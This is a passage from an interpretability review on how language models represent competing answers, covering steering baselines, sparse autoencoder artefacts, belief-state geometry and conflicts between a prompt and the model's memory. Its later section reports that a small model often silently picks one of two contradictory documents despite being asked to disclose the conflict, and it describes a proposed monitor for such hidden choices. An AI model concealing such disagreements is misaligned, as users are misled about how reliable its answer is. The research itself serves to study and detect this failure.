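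2. The components have opposite effects on the rival answers. Strengthening A raises answer A relative to answer B, and strengthening B does the reverse.
3. Removing one component helps the other's answer.
4. These effects are larger than those of matched random directions.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets a similar standard for steering. The direction for a target must raise log p(target) − log p(control), the direction for the control must lower it, and random directions must do neither. This difference is convenient because the softmax denominator cancels, leaving the gap between the two logits.

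That standard has no equivalent of the first test. Steering with a "Sydney" direction shows what the model does when that component is added, but the original activation may not have contained it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a successful steering vector as a control handle. Showing that the model itself uses the vector as a variable would require further evidence, such as the same effect on different kinds of text.

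### A worked example

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and each has its own component, at right angles to the others. A component of strength 4 gives its answer a logit of 4. In state 1 the logits are (4, 4, 0), and in state 2 they are (0, 0, 0). The table also includes two states in which A's logit is much higher than the others.

| State | Logits of A, B, C | Probability of A, B, C | Entropy (nats) | Probability of B without the A component |
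|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: two strong rivals | 4, 4, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 2: no support for any answer | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 3: A beats a strong rival | 8, 4, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 4: A has no rival | 8, 0, 0 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

A and B are equally strong in the first two states, so the gap between them can't distinguish conflict from ignorance. Entropy is lower in the conflicted state because A and B are both strong and leave little probability for C. A researcher who used entropy to measure conflict would therefore rate the state of ignorance as the more conflicted of the two.

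Removing the A component distinguishes state 1 from state 2, because B rises to 0.96 in state 1, while state 2 has no A component to remove and so doesn't change. The same intervention distinguishes state 3 from state 4, which both look like confident answers.

B's logit stays at 4 throughout state 1, and its lead over C doesn't change. Removing A raises B's probability only because the probabilities have to add up to 1, which is competition at the output. If removing A also raised B's logit relative to C, that would be evidence of a stronger kind of competition, in which the A component had been causing later layers to suppress B. The two findings are easy to confuse if a study reports only probabilities.

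In this example, a researcher could also have measured B's strength by its lead over C, without removing anything. This doesn't work in a middle layer, because later layers may amplify a component or be unaffected by it.

### What should a random direction match?

The usual control is a random vector of the same length as the real one, but two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead matched directions by how much they changed the output on unrelated prompts, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

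The test compared a vector with three families of 320 random directions each. The vector reduced the tendency of Qwen3-14B, an open model, to agree with users regardless of the facts. It changed the gap between two answers by 4.23 logits on average.

| How the random directions were made | Effect that 95% of them stayed below | Number that beat the real vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
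|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction in the space | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| From the same pairs of examples, with the sign of each pair's difference chosen at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The real vector's average effect passed the preregistered significance threshold against the first two families but not against the third, which was partly a comparison of the vector with itself. If the differences between paired examples mostly lie along one line, flipping some of their signs gives a shorter vector along much the same line, and rescaling restores its length. The four directions that beat the real vector all had cosines above 0.8 with it. Completely random directions are too easy to beat, because in a space this large they are at nearly right angles to everything of interest. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines alongside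 the test, which seems sensible and takes almost no extra work.

Other results for similar vectors are clearer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.124 in the intended behaviour across 109 settings. The gain was near zero for directions matched on length, built from shuffled labels or matched on KL divergence, although each comparison used only 20 random directions. The paper cautions that a direction can have a specific effect without being the only representation of the behaviour.

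Random directions are not always harmless either. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), some of the larger Qwen models drifted noticeably towards English when researchers added random vectors. A model may similarly fall back on its default answer when its activations are disturbed. If that answer is "Sydney", almost any damage to the activation will look like evidence of a "Sydney" component.

Random directions are a better comparison when they are more realistic. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes using the difference between two artificial activations that vary in the same way as real ones. When two answers compete, a third candidate answer would be an even stricter comparison. If removing an equally large "Melbourne" component helps "Sydney" as much as removing the "Canberra" component does, there is only weak evidence that "Canberra" and "Sydney" conflict.

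### Contributions that cancel

Suppose one attention head adds (3, −3, 0) to the three logits and an MLP adds (−3, 3, 0). The sum is (0, 0, 0), as in state 2. No method that starts from the summed activation can recover the two contributions, because the sum would be the same if neither component had added anything.

Splitting by source does reveal them. Removing the head's contribution gives B a probability of 0.95, and removing the MLP's gives A the same probability. In state 2 neither the head nor the MLP would have written anything, so removing their contributions would have no effect.

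When an attention head pushes towards answer A and an MLP cancels that push, whether to call this a conflict depends on which activation is examined. If the head is in an earlier layer than the MLP, an activation between them contains the head's push without the MLP's opposing one. If two heads in the same layer cancel each other, no later part of the model receives either push separately. In both cases the model computed two opposing contributions, but the final activation does not contain them as two components, so a study that examines only one late layer would report ignorance.

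### One feature or two?

The activation (4, 4) can be decomposed into two features of strength 4, or one feature of strength 5.66 along the diagonal. As with (5, 4) earlier, the sparsity penalty favours the single feature, because 5.66 is less than the two features' total of 8.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows that this preference is general. Whenever two different features explain one activation, a single feature aligned with that activation would explain it equally well with a lower sparsity penalty. With an unlimited dictionary, one optimal solution gives every activation its own feature. Larger dictionaries are often attractive because their features are more specific, but they also have more room for a feature that means "Canberra or Sydney".

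Real dictionaries are limited, and two tendencies that vary independently can keep separate features. But Dorrell proves that a general feature and a specific one that is active only when the general one is, such as "dog" and "labrador", form an unstable pair unless their directions are identical. Training tends to replace the pair with features that are never active together, for example by making "dog" inactive whenever "labrador" is active. A search for two features in the same activation may therefore fail because of how the dictionary was trained.

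Removing the diagonal feature changes the logits from (4, 4, 0) to (0, 0, 0), which makes both answers less likely, so the feature fails the test for opposite effects. Subtracting 4 along A alone gives (0, 4, 0), which makes B more likely. But this doesn't show that two features are the right description, because subtracting that vector from the activation has the same effect on the model under either description.

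Other activations can help show whether A and B are separate features. If they often appear in different proportions, such as (4, 0), (1, 5) and (3, 2), two features describe the data better than one. If they always rise and fall together, a single feature along the diagonal is the simpler description. It is also evidence for two features if different attention heads or neurons write A and B, because the model then has separate mechanisms for them.

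### Opposed features on a single axis

Some apparent rivals are the two halves of one scale, which a sparse autoencoder with nonnegative strengths has to split between two features.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied sparse autoencoder features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They scored each feature by how nearly opposite its encoder and decoder directions were to those of its best match. Most features active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 out of 1, which means they form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions along a shared axis. When the researchers removed the space spanned by the frequent features from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on the remainder, almost no frequent features appeared. The axes are therefore real properties of the activations, but the autoencoder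 creates the division of each axis into two features.

Dorrell derives that, with a very small sparsity penalty, an autoencoder should split a quantity into two opposed features if it is active more than half the time, and give it a single feature if it is active less often. Such pairs disappear in autoencoders that allow negative strengths, so retraining with signed strengths is a direct check on whether a pair is an artefact.

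An even simpler check is to look for both features in the same activation, but an opposed pair is particularly bad at detecting conflict. The two features read opposite directions, so normally at most one can be active. If one feature measures A minus B and its partner measures B minus A, both are zero at (4, 4, 0), where A and B are equal.

A pair of features can pass a steering test even when the original activation contained no conflict. In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found pairs that seemed to track which of two topics a text was currently about. In one document, one feature was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. Steering towards either feature often changed the continuation to the matching topic. For the 11 most successful pairs, a second model correctly identified which side a continuation matched in about 95% of cases or more when given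 examples from the same document. When given examples from other documents, it labelled 53–80% of continuations unclear. Each pair may work like a switch whose two positions mean different things in each text. Steering the switch both ways produces opposite effects, even though the original activation contained only one setting.

Another pair was related to uncertainty. Its activity correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's output, and removing it lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the final normalisation, which suggests that the pair acts by rescaling all the logits together. The two features point in opposite directions but do not favour rival answers. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequent features they found, so there may be other kinds of opposed pair.

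### Features that are never active together

A negative correlation between two features across prompts can also suggest a conflict that doesn't occur on any single prompt. Suppose one feature is active on questions about rivers and another on questions about composers. If each is active at a fixed strength on 30% of prompts, and they are never active on the same prompt, their correlation is −0.43. They don't compete, because they are never present in the same activation.

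Features that really conflict can be positively correlated. If features A and B both have activation 4 on the ambiguous half of a dataset and 0 on the other half, their correlation is 1. Training makes correlation an even less reliable sign of conflict, because it tends to favour features that exclude each other. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) defines rivalry as a negative correlation across prompts, so both problems affect its measure.

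### Conflict or a probability estimate?

A component for "Canberra" and another for "Sydney" might be two parts of one sensible estimate. If the evidence for the two answers is evenly balanced, a good predictor should give each a probability of one half, and it can do this without any internal conflict.

The best evidence that transformers, the type of network behind language models, store such estimates comes from small models. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained them on text from hidden Markov models. These are processes that move at random between hidden states and produce a token at each step. An ideal observer of the tokens keeps a list η of probabilities for the hidden states, called a belief state, and updates it after each token x:

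new η = η·T(x) / (sum of the entries of η·T(x))

Each entry of the table T(x) is the probability of producing x and moving from one given state to another.

With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty, and the midpoint of a side represents an even split between two states. For a process called Mess3, the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. The researchers used linear regression to predict these beliefs from the model's 64-dimensional activations, and the predictions formed the same fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which activation, the predictions collapsed to a single point.

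A second process had 36 belief states, many of which led to the same next-token prediction, but the model still represented them differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers, so reading the last layer alone would have missed part of it.

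In this picture, state 1 is a point very close to the midpoint between A and B, and state 2 is the centre of the triangle. Moving the activation towards the A corner would raise A and lower B, and most random directions would have a smaller effect. An ordinary probability estimate could therefore pass all four tests for conflict. The tests can show that an activation contains support for two rival answers, but not that the model has failed to combine its evidence properly.

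Two further predictions could help to separate the readings. When only two answers are possible, two independent components can represent "both strong" and "both weak" differently, but a probability estimate cannot, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. An estimate should also follow the rules of probability. If A and B start out equally likely and the model reads a clue that is three times as likely under A, the estimate should move to 75% for A and 25% for B. Checking this requires knowing the correct probabilities, which researchers rarely do for natural text.

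In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a larger model along one of eight directions while it wrote ordinary-looking text, switching between directions according to known rules. A model with 110 million parameters was then trained on the text alone. A linear probe on its activations predicted the probabilities of an ideal observer, which had access to the larger model, with an R² of 0.49. The probe identified the current direction correctly 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for the ideal observer. Part of the probe's performance comes from recognising the eight styles, since a model trained on text with different switching rules still reached an R² of 0.41.

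The evidence from larger models is thinner. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape can arise without any mixture if each feature covers a different part of some range. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of 13 groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. Only one of the five had corners with clear enough meanings for a steering test. It seemed to track grammatical person, and its steering score of 0.42 was not far above the best random group's 0.36. Nobody has shown this geometry for rival answers to a factual question in a large model.

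### When do sparse autoencoder features reflect the model?

All of this assumes that the features are connected to what the model computes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. So a feature for a rarely mentioned city could easily be missing even if the reconstruction looks good.

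The researchers also trained autoencoders on real activations with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones on the interpretability of their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and about as well on targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own components.

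Directions that stay close to their random starting points can still reflect a lot of learning, so this result doesn't mean that trained features are no better than random ones. In one version, each direction could move until its cosine with its random starting point fell to 0.8. It could then have a cosine of 0.6 with some other, meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

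Faithfulness can also depend heavily on the layer. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced activations in Llama-3-8B with reconstructions from their strongest features and let the rest of the model run as usual. The most likely next token stayed the same 0.8% of the time at layer 4, 18% at layer 16 and 67% at layer 30. Reconstructions in early layers were less accurate, and the remaining layers amplified their errors. Results changed much less with depth in GPT-2 Small. Keeping a fixed number of features may have made some autoencoders look worse than they would under their normal settings.

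Evidence of a conflict between two features at layer 4 would mean little if it came from running the model on such a reconstruction. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by subtracting one feature's contribution from the original activation, as Liu and Deng did. This keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to capture, so the edit tests that direction in the real model even if the autoencoder describes the rest of the activation badly.

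The type of text also matters. Dorrell checked whether pairs of features in a GPT-2 autoencoder met the conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy. Dorrell found no violations among 3,700 features on the kind of web text used for training, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one feature was active only rarely in English, on French loan words, but throughout French text. Prompts that researchers write to create a conflict, such as a passage stating that Sydney is the capital of Australia, may also be unlike the training text. The same check is worth running on such prompts before interpreting any pair of features as rivals.

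## What happens when the prompt contradicts the model's memory?

Researchers can create a conflict by putting a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asking for the capital of Poland. The model can copy "London" from the prompt (the in-context answer) or recall "Warsaw" from its training (the memorised answer). This kind of conflict is easier to study than one that arises by itself, because the researcher knows both candidate answers in advance.

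Whether the model should answer from the prompt or from memory depends on the case. A user who pastes in recent news wants the model to rely on it, but if the pasted text contains a mistake, the user may want the model to notice.

The researcher also has to check that the model has memorised the answer, by asking the question without the false statement. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models on several kinds of fact. The GPT-2 models, and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name any of the book authors in the test. When one of these models copies a false author from the prompt, it has little or no memory for the prompt to contradict, so the case is closer to ignorance than to conflict.

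A model that handled the contradiction well would detect it, choose an answer and tell the user about the disagreement. These steps may depend on separate components. Copying "London" from the prompt doesn't require recalling "Warsaw" from memory, so a model could choose an answer without detecting any conflict. Most early research measured only which answer the model chose.

### Attention heads that favour each answer

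*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) paired each country with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. Pythia-1.4B gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the in-context one 26%. It was more likely to give the memorised capital when the country's name was common in its training data, and less likely to copy the false capital when that city's name was common.

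The researchers then calculated how much each attention head directly added to the gap between the two logits. One head in layer 15 consistently shifted the gap towards the memorised answer, and one in layer 19 shifted it towards the in-context answer. Multiplying the layer-15 head's output by −0.7 raised use of the in-context answer from 26% to 86.2% and reduced memorised answers to 4%. The paper's abstract gives 88% instead of 86.2%.

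Multiplying a head's output by a negative number reverses its effect rather than just removing it. If the head adds 2 to the lead of "Warsaw" over "London", removing it lowers that lead by 2, but multiplying its output by −0.7 lowers the lead by 3.4, because the head now pushes towards "London". The experiment therefore shows that one head can have a lot of control over the answer, but it doesn't cleanly test whether the model answers "London" once the push towards "Warsaw" is gone.

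Pushing the model towards memorised answers was harder, and strengthening the same head raised them only from 43% to 50%. The head also promoted geographical words in general. On CounterFact, a dataset that covers many kinds of fact, the interventions reduced both memorised and in-context answers. The head probably helps the model recall places, and there is little evidence that it chooses between memory and context in general.

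Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, followed the true and false answers through the layers of GPT-2 small. They used 10,000 facts that the model could complete correctly and put a false version before each one. For example, one prompt redefined the iPhone as a Google product and then stopped just before naming its developer. The model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96% of cases.

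In the early layers, the logit lens showed the strongest support for "Apple" at the word "iPhone" and for "Google" at the word "Google". Attention heads then carried both answers to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The average logits of both answers rose there from below 1 to about 15, and the false answer's average became clearly higher after the fifth layer.

This looks like two rival components in one activation, although the logits of other companies, such as Microsoft, may have risen too.

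Several attention heads in the later layers copied the false answer, "Google". Two others, in the last two layers, accounted for about 70% of the total push in favour of the true answer, "Apple". These two heads attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit without giving "Apple" any special boost, so in this case the push towards the true answer came mostly from suppressing the copied one.

Interventions supported this interpretation. Removing both heads reduced true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying both heads' attention to the false answer by five raised true answers to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three attention values raised true answers from 30% to 50%.

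The measurements by Ortu and colleagues fit a conflict between "copy Google" and "don't copy Google" better than one between "Google" and "Apple". In the first kind of conflict, weakening the copying component helps whichever answer is next most likely, and "Apple" benefits only because it already has support from elsewhere in the model.

### Is there a separate signal for the conflict itself?

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a sign that a model had detected the contradiction. They asked Llama 3 8B each question without any supporting text and recorded its answer. They then repeated the question with a passage that either agreed with that answer or contradicted it, and trained a probe on the activation at the last position before the response to distinguish the two cases.

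In the early layers the probe did no better than chance. Its accuracy began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% around layers 13 and 14. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern on three datasets.

A 90% accurate probe is good evidence that the activations differ between the two kinds of passage, but the probe may be detecting something other than the conflict. One of the datasets, NQ-Swap, creates contradictions by swapping a new name into a true passage, which may make the passage read oddly. A useful control would be altered passages about facts the model hasn't memorized, since those passages can't contradict its memory.

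Zhao and colleagues trained another probe, using only the contradictory passages, to predict whether the model would use the passage or its memory. This probe was most accurate around layers 16 and 17. They conclude that the model chooses a source after detecting the conflict. The order of the layers is consistent with that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the choice depends on the conflict signal.

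The activations were also more concentrated in a few large entries when the model used the passage than when it used its memory. To illustrate, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but the first is more concentrated. In Llama 3 8B, three measures of concentration all showed this difference from about layer 20 to layer 30, while the overall size of the activations hardly differed.

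The reason for this difference is unknown. The difference appears after the choice is readable, so it may be a consequence of copying. It also isn't tied to any one direction, so a search for rival directions could miss it.

### Steering the choice with sparse autoencoder features

In a follow-up, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, the team tried to change the choice. Their method, SpARE, works in four steps:

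1. Collect activations from contradictory prompts and sort them by whether the model used the passage or its memory.
2. Find the SAE features whose strengths carry the most information about which source the model used.
3. Label each of these a passage feature or a memory feature, depending on which group it is stronger in.
4. To steer towards memory, subtract the passage features and add the memory features. To steer towards the passage, do the reverse.

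The edit depends on what is already in the activation. If a feature to be removed has strength z and its usual strength is c, the method subtracts min(z, c). If a feature to be added has usual strength m, the method adds max(m − z, 0). The edited activation is

h′ = h + α(added features − removed features)

where α sets the size of the change. The researchers edited the original activation because replacing it with an edited reconstruction reduced accuracy almost to zero.

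The table gives the share of answers on NQ-Swap that matched each source before and after steering towards it.

| Model | Memorised answer | Passage answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6% → 47.5% | 42.7% → 77.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.2% → 43.8% | 41.7% → 69.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.3% → 44.1% | 46.0% → 73.8% |

These effects are large, and SpARE beat the other steering methods in the comparison, but it's less clear that the two sets of features compete. If they did, removing the passage features alone should have made the model give the memorised answer. But when the researchers only removed features, the model gave neither answer. When they only added features, the results were worse than with no steering. The removed features may do something that both answers need, or removing them may have damaged the activation.

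When the researchers steered Llama 3 8B towards memory at layer 15, the conflict probe immediately became worse at recognising contradictory passages, while steering towards the passage made it better. If the conflict signal were independent of the model's choice between memory and the passage, steering that choice should not have affected it. Either the features carry both kinds of information, or the probe was partly measuring how much the model was relying on the passage.

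### A single direction for using the context

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) tell the model whether to answer from the prompt or from memory. Each prompt contains a false statement, a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both instructions.

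To find where the instruction takes effect, they copied the outputs of attention layers from one version of a prompt into the other. Changing layers 12 to 16 at the last position was enough to reverse the choice. They then trained a single direction u at layer 16, so that exchanging only the projection on u between the two versions would also reverse it. To steer the model, they set that projection to a fixed number:

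h′ = h − (u·h)u + c·u

Setting c to 6 makes the model use the context, and setting it to −6 makes it use memory. With this intervention and no written instruction, the model got 83% of pairs right, compared with 95% with the instruction.

The training procedure selected u for its ability to change the answer, so we should expect some success on similar prompts. More impressively, the same direction worked in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had never been trained on the task. Steering got 73% of pairs right in that model, much better than written instructions did. Without examples, steering failed completely in the base model, which hasn't learned to follow instructions. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

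The direction seems to control which answer the later layers retrieve. It doesn't represent either answer, since the same two values of c work for questions about different subjects. At the last position, the in-context answer had a low probability until after layer 24, and the two answers depended on partly different sets of layers. If the model selects a source first and then retrieves only one answer, the last position might never contain two strong rival answers.

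Ortu and colleagues saw both answers grow stronger together in GPT-2, so a conflict may take different forms in different models and tasks. The explicit instruction could also explain the contrast, because a model told to ignore the context doesn't have to compare the two answers, while a model with no instruction may need to.

Like any single contrast between two options, the projection on u measures only the balance between context and memory, so it can't show how strongly the two conflict.

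### Why is copying easier to induce than recall?

In both the head-scaling and SAE experiments, it was easier to push a model towards the prompt than towards its memory. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) studied this asymmetry in three small models: Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B.

The experiment used pairs of sentences that contained the same false answer. For example, Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, but one sentence placed it in the Americas, and the other mentioned the Americas in an unrelated remark about heirloom seeds. Models usually copied the false answer from the relevant sentence but not from the unrelated one. The steering vector was the average activation for unrelated sentences minus the average for relevant ones, over 7,642 examples.

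Subtracting 3 times this vector was enough to make a model copy from an unrelated sentence. This worked at the subject of the question, the false answer or the last token, and the text stayed fluent. Restoring recall took 30 times the vector, worked only at the false answer's tokens and made the text much less fluent.

"Easier" here refers to the size and placement of the intervention, not to how often copying succeeded. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best settings for restoring the memorised answer worked in 66%, 74% and 25% of cases for the three models, while the best settings for copying worked in 34%, 46% and 15%.

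Some of the asymmetry may come from the prompt, which instructed the models to copy the answer from the context if they found one there and to use their own knowledge otherwise. Steering towards recall therefore had to overcome an instruction. The vector may also represent whether a sentence is relevant to the question. Relevance would affect which source the model uses, but a model can represent a sentence as relevant without representing it as true or as contradicting its memory.

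When Farahani and colleagues added the vector at the false answer, later layers paid less attention to that answer and more to the subject of the question, and the memorised answer then overtook the false one. As with the two heads in GPT-2, the model gave the memorised answer when something interfered with copying. These two quite different interventions suggest that copying is often the default in these experiments, and that the model has to suppress it to recall the memorised answer. All the models were small, and the effects were much weaker in the 1B model than in the two 2B models.

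### How much depends on the model and the wording?

In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues published the broadest test of these ideas. They repeated the world-capitals experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families, and added five other kinds of fact.

Larger models generally relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of memorised answers. The frequency of a country's name had a less consistent effect, which appeared in 17 of the 31 models but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. These two models trained on far more text, so they may know even obscure capitals well. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or reasoning model, had no consistent effect. It reduced the use of memory by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral.

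Wording mattered more than any of these. With the usual question-and-answer format, the post-trained Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital. When the researchers replaced the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the share rose to 95%. Small changes to the context also had large effects:

- Repeating the false statement once raised use of the in-context answer to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model.
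- Adding about 128 tokens of unrelated prose on plant cells, between the false statement and the question, raised it from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B. The same kind of text reduced it by 38.8 points in the base version of Ministral 3B.
- Changing the statement to say that London is *not* the capital reduced use of "London" by 42 points in Pythia-12B, but had little effect in the smallest Pythia model.

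The last result shows that a model can copy a word from the prompt with little understanding of what the prompt says. A model that repeats "London" after the prompt says London is the wrong answer probably did not compare that statement with its memory.

Given these results, it is risky to treat a direction found with one prompt format as a general component for choosing sources, because the direction might depend on the format as heavily as the answers do. Individual heads have a similar problem. In a 2025 study by Gaotang Li and colleagues, cited by Fouilhé and colleagues, heads that favoured context and heads that favoured memory could switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict.

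The study also used the logit lens to compare the two answers layer by layer. In every model family, a clear preference appeared only in the second half of the network. This timing roughly matches the other studies, but the logit lens works poorly in earlier layers, so the choice could still begin there.

### When two documents disagree

Studying contradictions between two documents in the prompt avoids much of the uncertainty about what the model remembers. These contradictions are also common in practice, because many systems retrieve several documents for a model. Models often don't mention them. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfali and Östling hid three incompatible statements in long texts and found that models almost always confidently picked one.

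*Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examined what happens inside two small models when a prompt contradicts their memory. Each prompt contained a question and two documents with different answers. In one prompt, one document dated Ireland's independence to 1922 and the other to 1985. Most experiments used a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, and some used Gemma 3 1B as a check.

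#### Which document does the model use?

The researchers sorted prompts by which document the answer came from and took the difference between the two groups' mean activations, which they call a source-choice direction. In layer 13 of Qwen, the projection onto this direction identified the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.994 on new questions. The AUROC stayed above 0.99 when they swapped the order of the documents, so the direction wasn't just tracking which document contained the truth. Gemma had a similar direction in layer 12, with an AUROC of 0.980.

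Steering changed the answers too. Qwen originally used the second document in 51.5% of 200 test prompts. Adding the direction raised this to 74.7% of the prompts with a clear answer, and subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2%. With a matched random direction, the share stayed between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect in Gemma was much smaller. Steering changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 trials, compared with 2 for a random direction.

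About 156 MLP neurons, mostly in layers 11 to 14, contributed to this signal in Qwen. The sum of their outputs along the source-choice direction identified the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.934. Two of 100 random sets of neurons had an AUROC at least as high, but none separated the two groups by as large an average gap.

For questions that the model couldn't answer from memory, the neurons' signal was also stronger when the documents contradicted each other than when they agreed or when there was only one document. The signal therefore depends on both the contradiction and the choice, so it doesn't cleanly separate detecting a conflict from resolving it. When two documents agree, there is also less for a source-choice signal to represent.

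The signal's timing raises doubts about calling it "commitment". Assefa and Cho averaged the activations over the tokens around the answer, and the signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt and at the start of the response. A near-perfect score may therefore partly reflect the answer the model was already writing. In a check on 30 questions, the logit lens showed a preference for one answer's first token at a median of layer 4.5, well before the neurons' signal appeared at layer 11, so they describe the neurons' signal as a later readout of commitment, not the place where the preference begins. The steering results still show that the direction can influence the model's choice.

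#### Does the model report the disagreement?

Even when the prompt asked Qwen to mention any conflict, it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 responses. In 22.4% it mentioned the conflict and declined to take a side. Another language model labelled the responses, and when the researchers checked the labels, they found them noisy near the boundary between a passing mention of the conflict and no mention.

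The researchers computed another direction from the difference in mean activations between responses that disclosed the conflict and responses that didn't. This direction was harder to read and to steer with than the one for source choice.

| In Qwen | Source choice | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 13 | 17 |
| Best token position | Tokens around the answer | Last token before the response |
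| AUROC on new questions | 0.994 | 0.767 for any mention, 0.855 for declining to take a side |
| Result of steering | Second document's share moved from 51.5% to 74.7% or 32.2% | Up to 29 of 109 silent responses mentioned the conflict |

In all 109 responses, the model had given a one-sided answer despite a request in the prompt to disclose the conflict. The researchers kept only questions that Qwen couldn't answer from memory. Adding another direction in layer 23, which discouraged one-sided answers, raised the number of responses that mentioned the conflict to 46, of which 27 took no side. But 56 of the 109 were still one-sided, so the model's failure to mention the conflict was only partly reversible.

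The disclosure signal is clearest in a deeper layer than the source-choice signal, but it appears earlier in the text. It is readable before the response begins, while source choice is clearest when the model reaches its answer. Qwen's tendency to disclose may therefore already be set before its choice of document becomes easy to read, so the evidence doesn't show that it first picks a document and then decides whether to admit it.

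The directions for source choice and disclosure were found at different layers and positions, which is some evidence that the two are separate, and Gemma showed the same broad pattern. But the directions came from different prompts and different kinds of label, and noisy labels would lower the AUROC for disclosure even if the model represented it clearly. A more direct test would be to steer the source-choice direction and check whether disclosure stays the same, then steer the disclosure direction and check whether the model still favours the same document. The direction that discouraged one-sided answers suggests some overlap, since a model that takes no side has changed both its choice and its report.

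Assefa and Cho propose monitoring for answers in which the source-choice signal is strong but the text doesn't mention the disagreement. This could work even if the two signals overlap, since the monitor only needs a good reading of the choice and a check of the final text. Because the reading is best around the answer, the monitor would probably be more useful for adding a warning afterwards than for preventing the one-sided answer.

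## What traces of competition appear when a model is uncertain?

In the experiments on contradictory prompts, researchers knew both candidate answers before they looked inside the model, but they don't know the candidates in advance when a question is just hard for the model. To study this ordinary uncertainty, they look for more general signs, such as features that seem to exclude each other or directions that represent doubt, and check whether these signs are associated with varied or wrong answers.

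### Features that exclude each other

The most direct search for competition is the feature rivalry study that Harshavardhan published in May 2026, which defines rivalry as a negative correlation between two sparse autoencoder features across prompts. The study put questions from PopQA to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B and sampled 20 answers to each. It measured how varied the answers were with

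H = −(Σ p log p) / log 20

where p is the share of answers that begin with a given word. H is 0 if all 20 answers begin with the same word and 1 if they all begin differently. The study compared 200 questions with H above 0.7 and 200 with H below 0.5.

At 13 layers, Harshavardhan took the activation at the last token of each question, found which features were active on average, and sampled 300 of them. Harshavardhan then correlated every pair of these features across the 200 questions in a group. The rivalry score is the 5th percentile of those correlations, so a more negative score means stronger rivalry.

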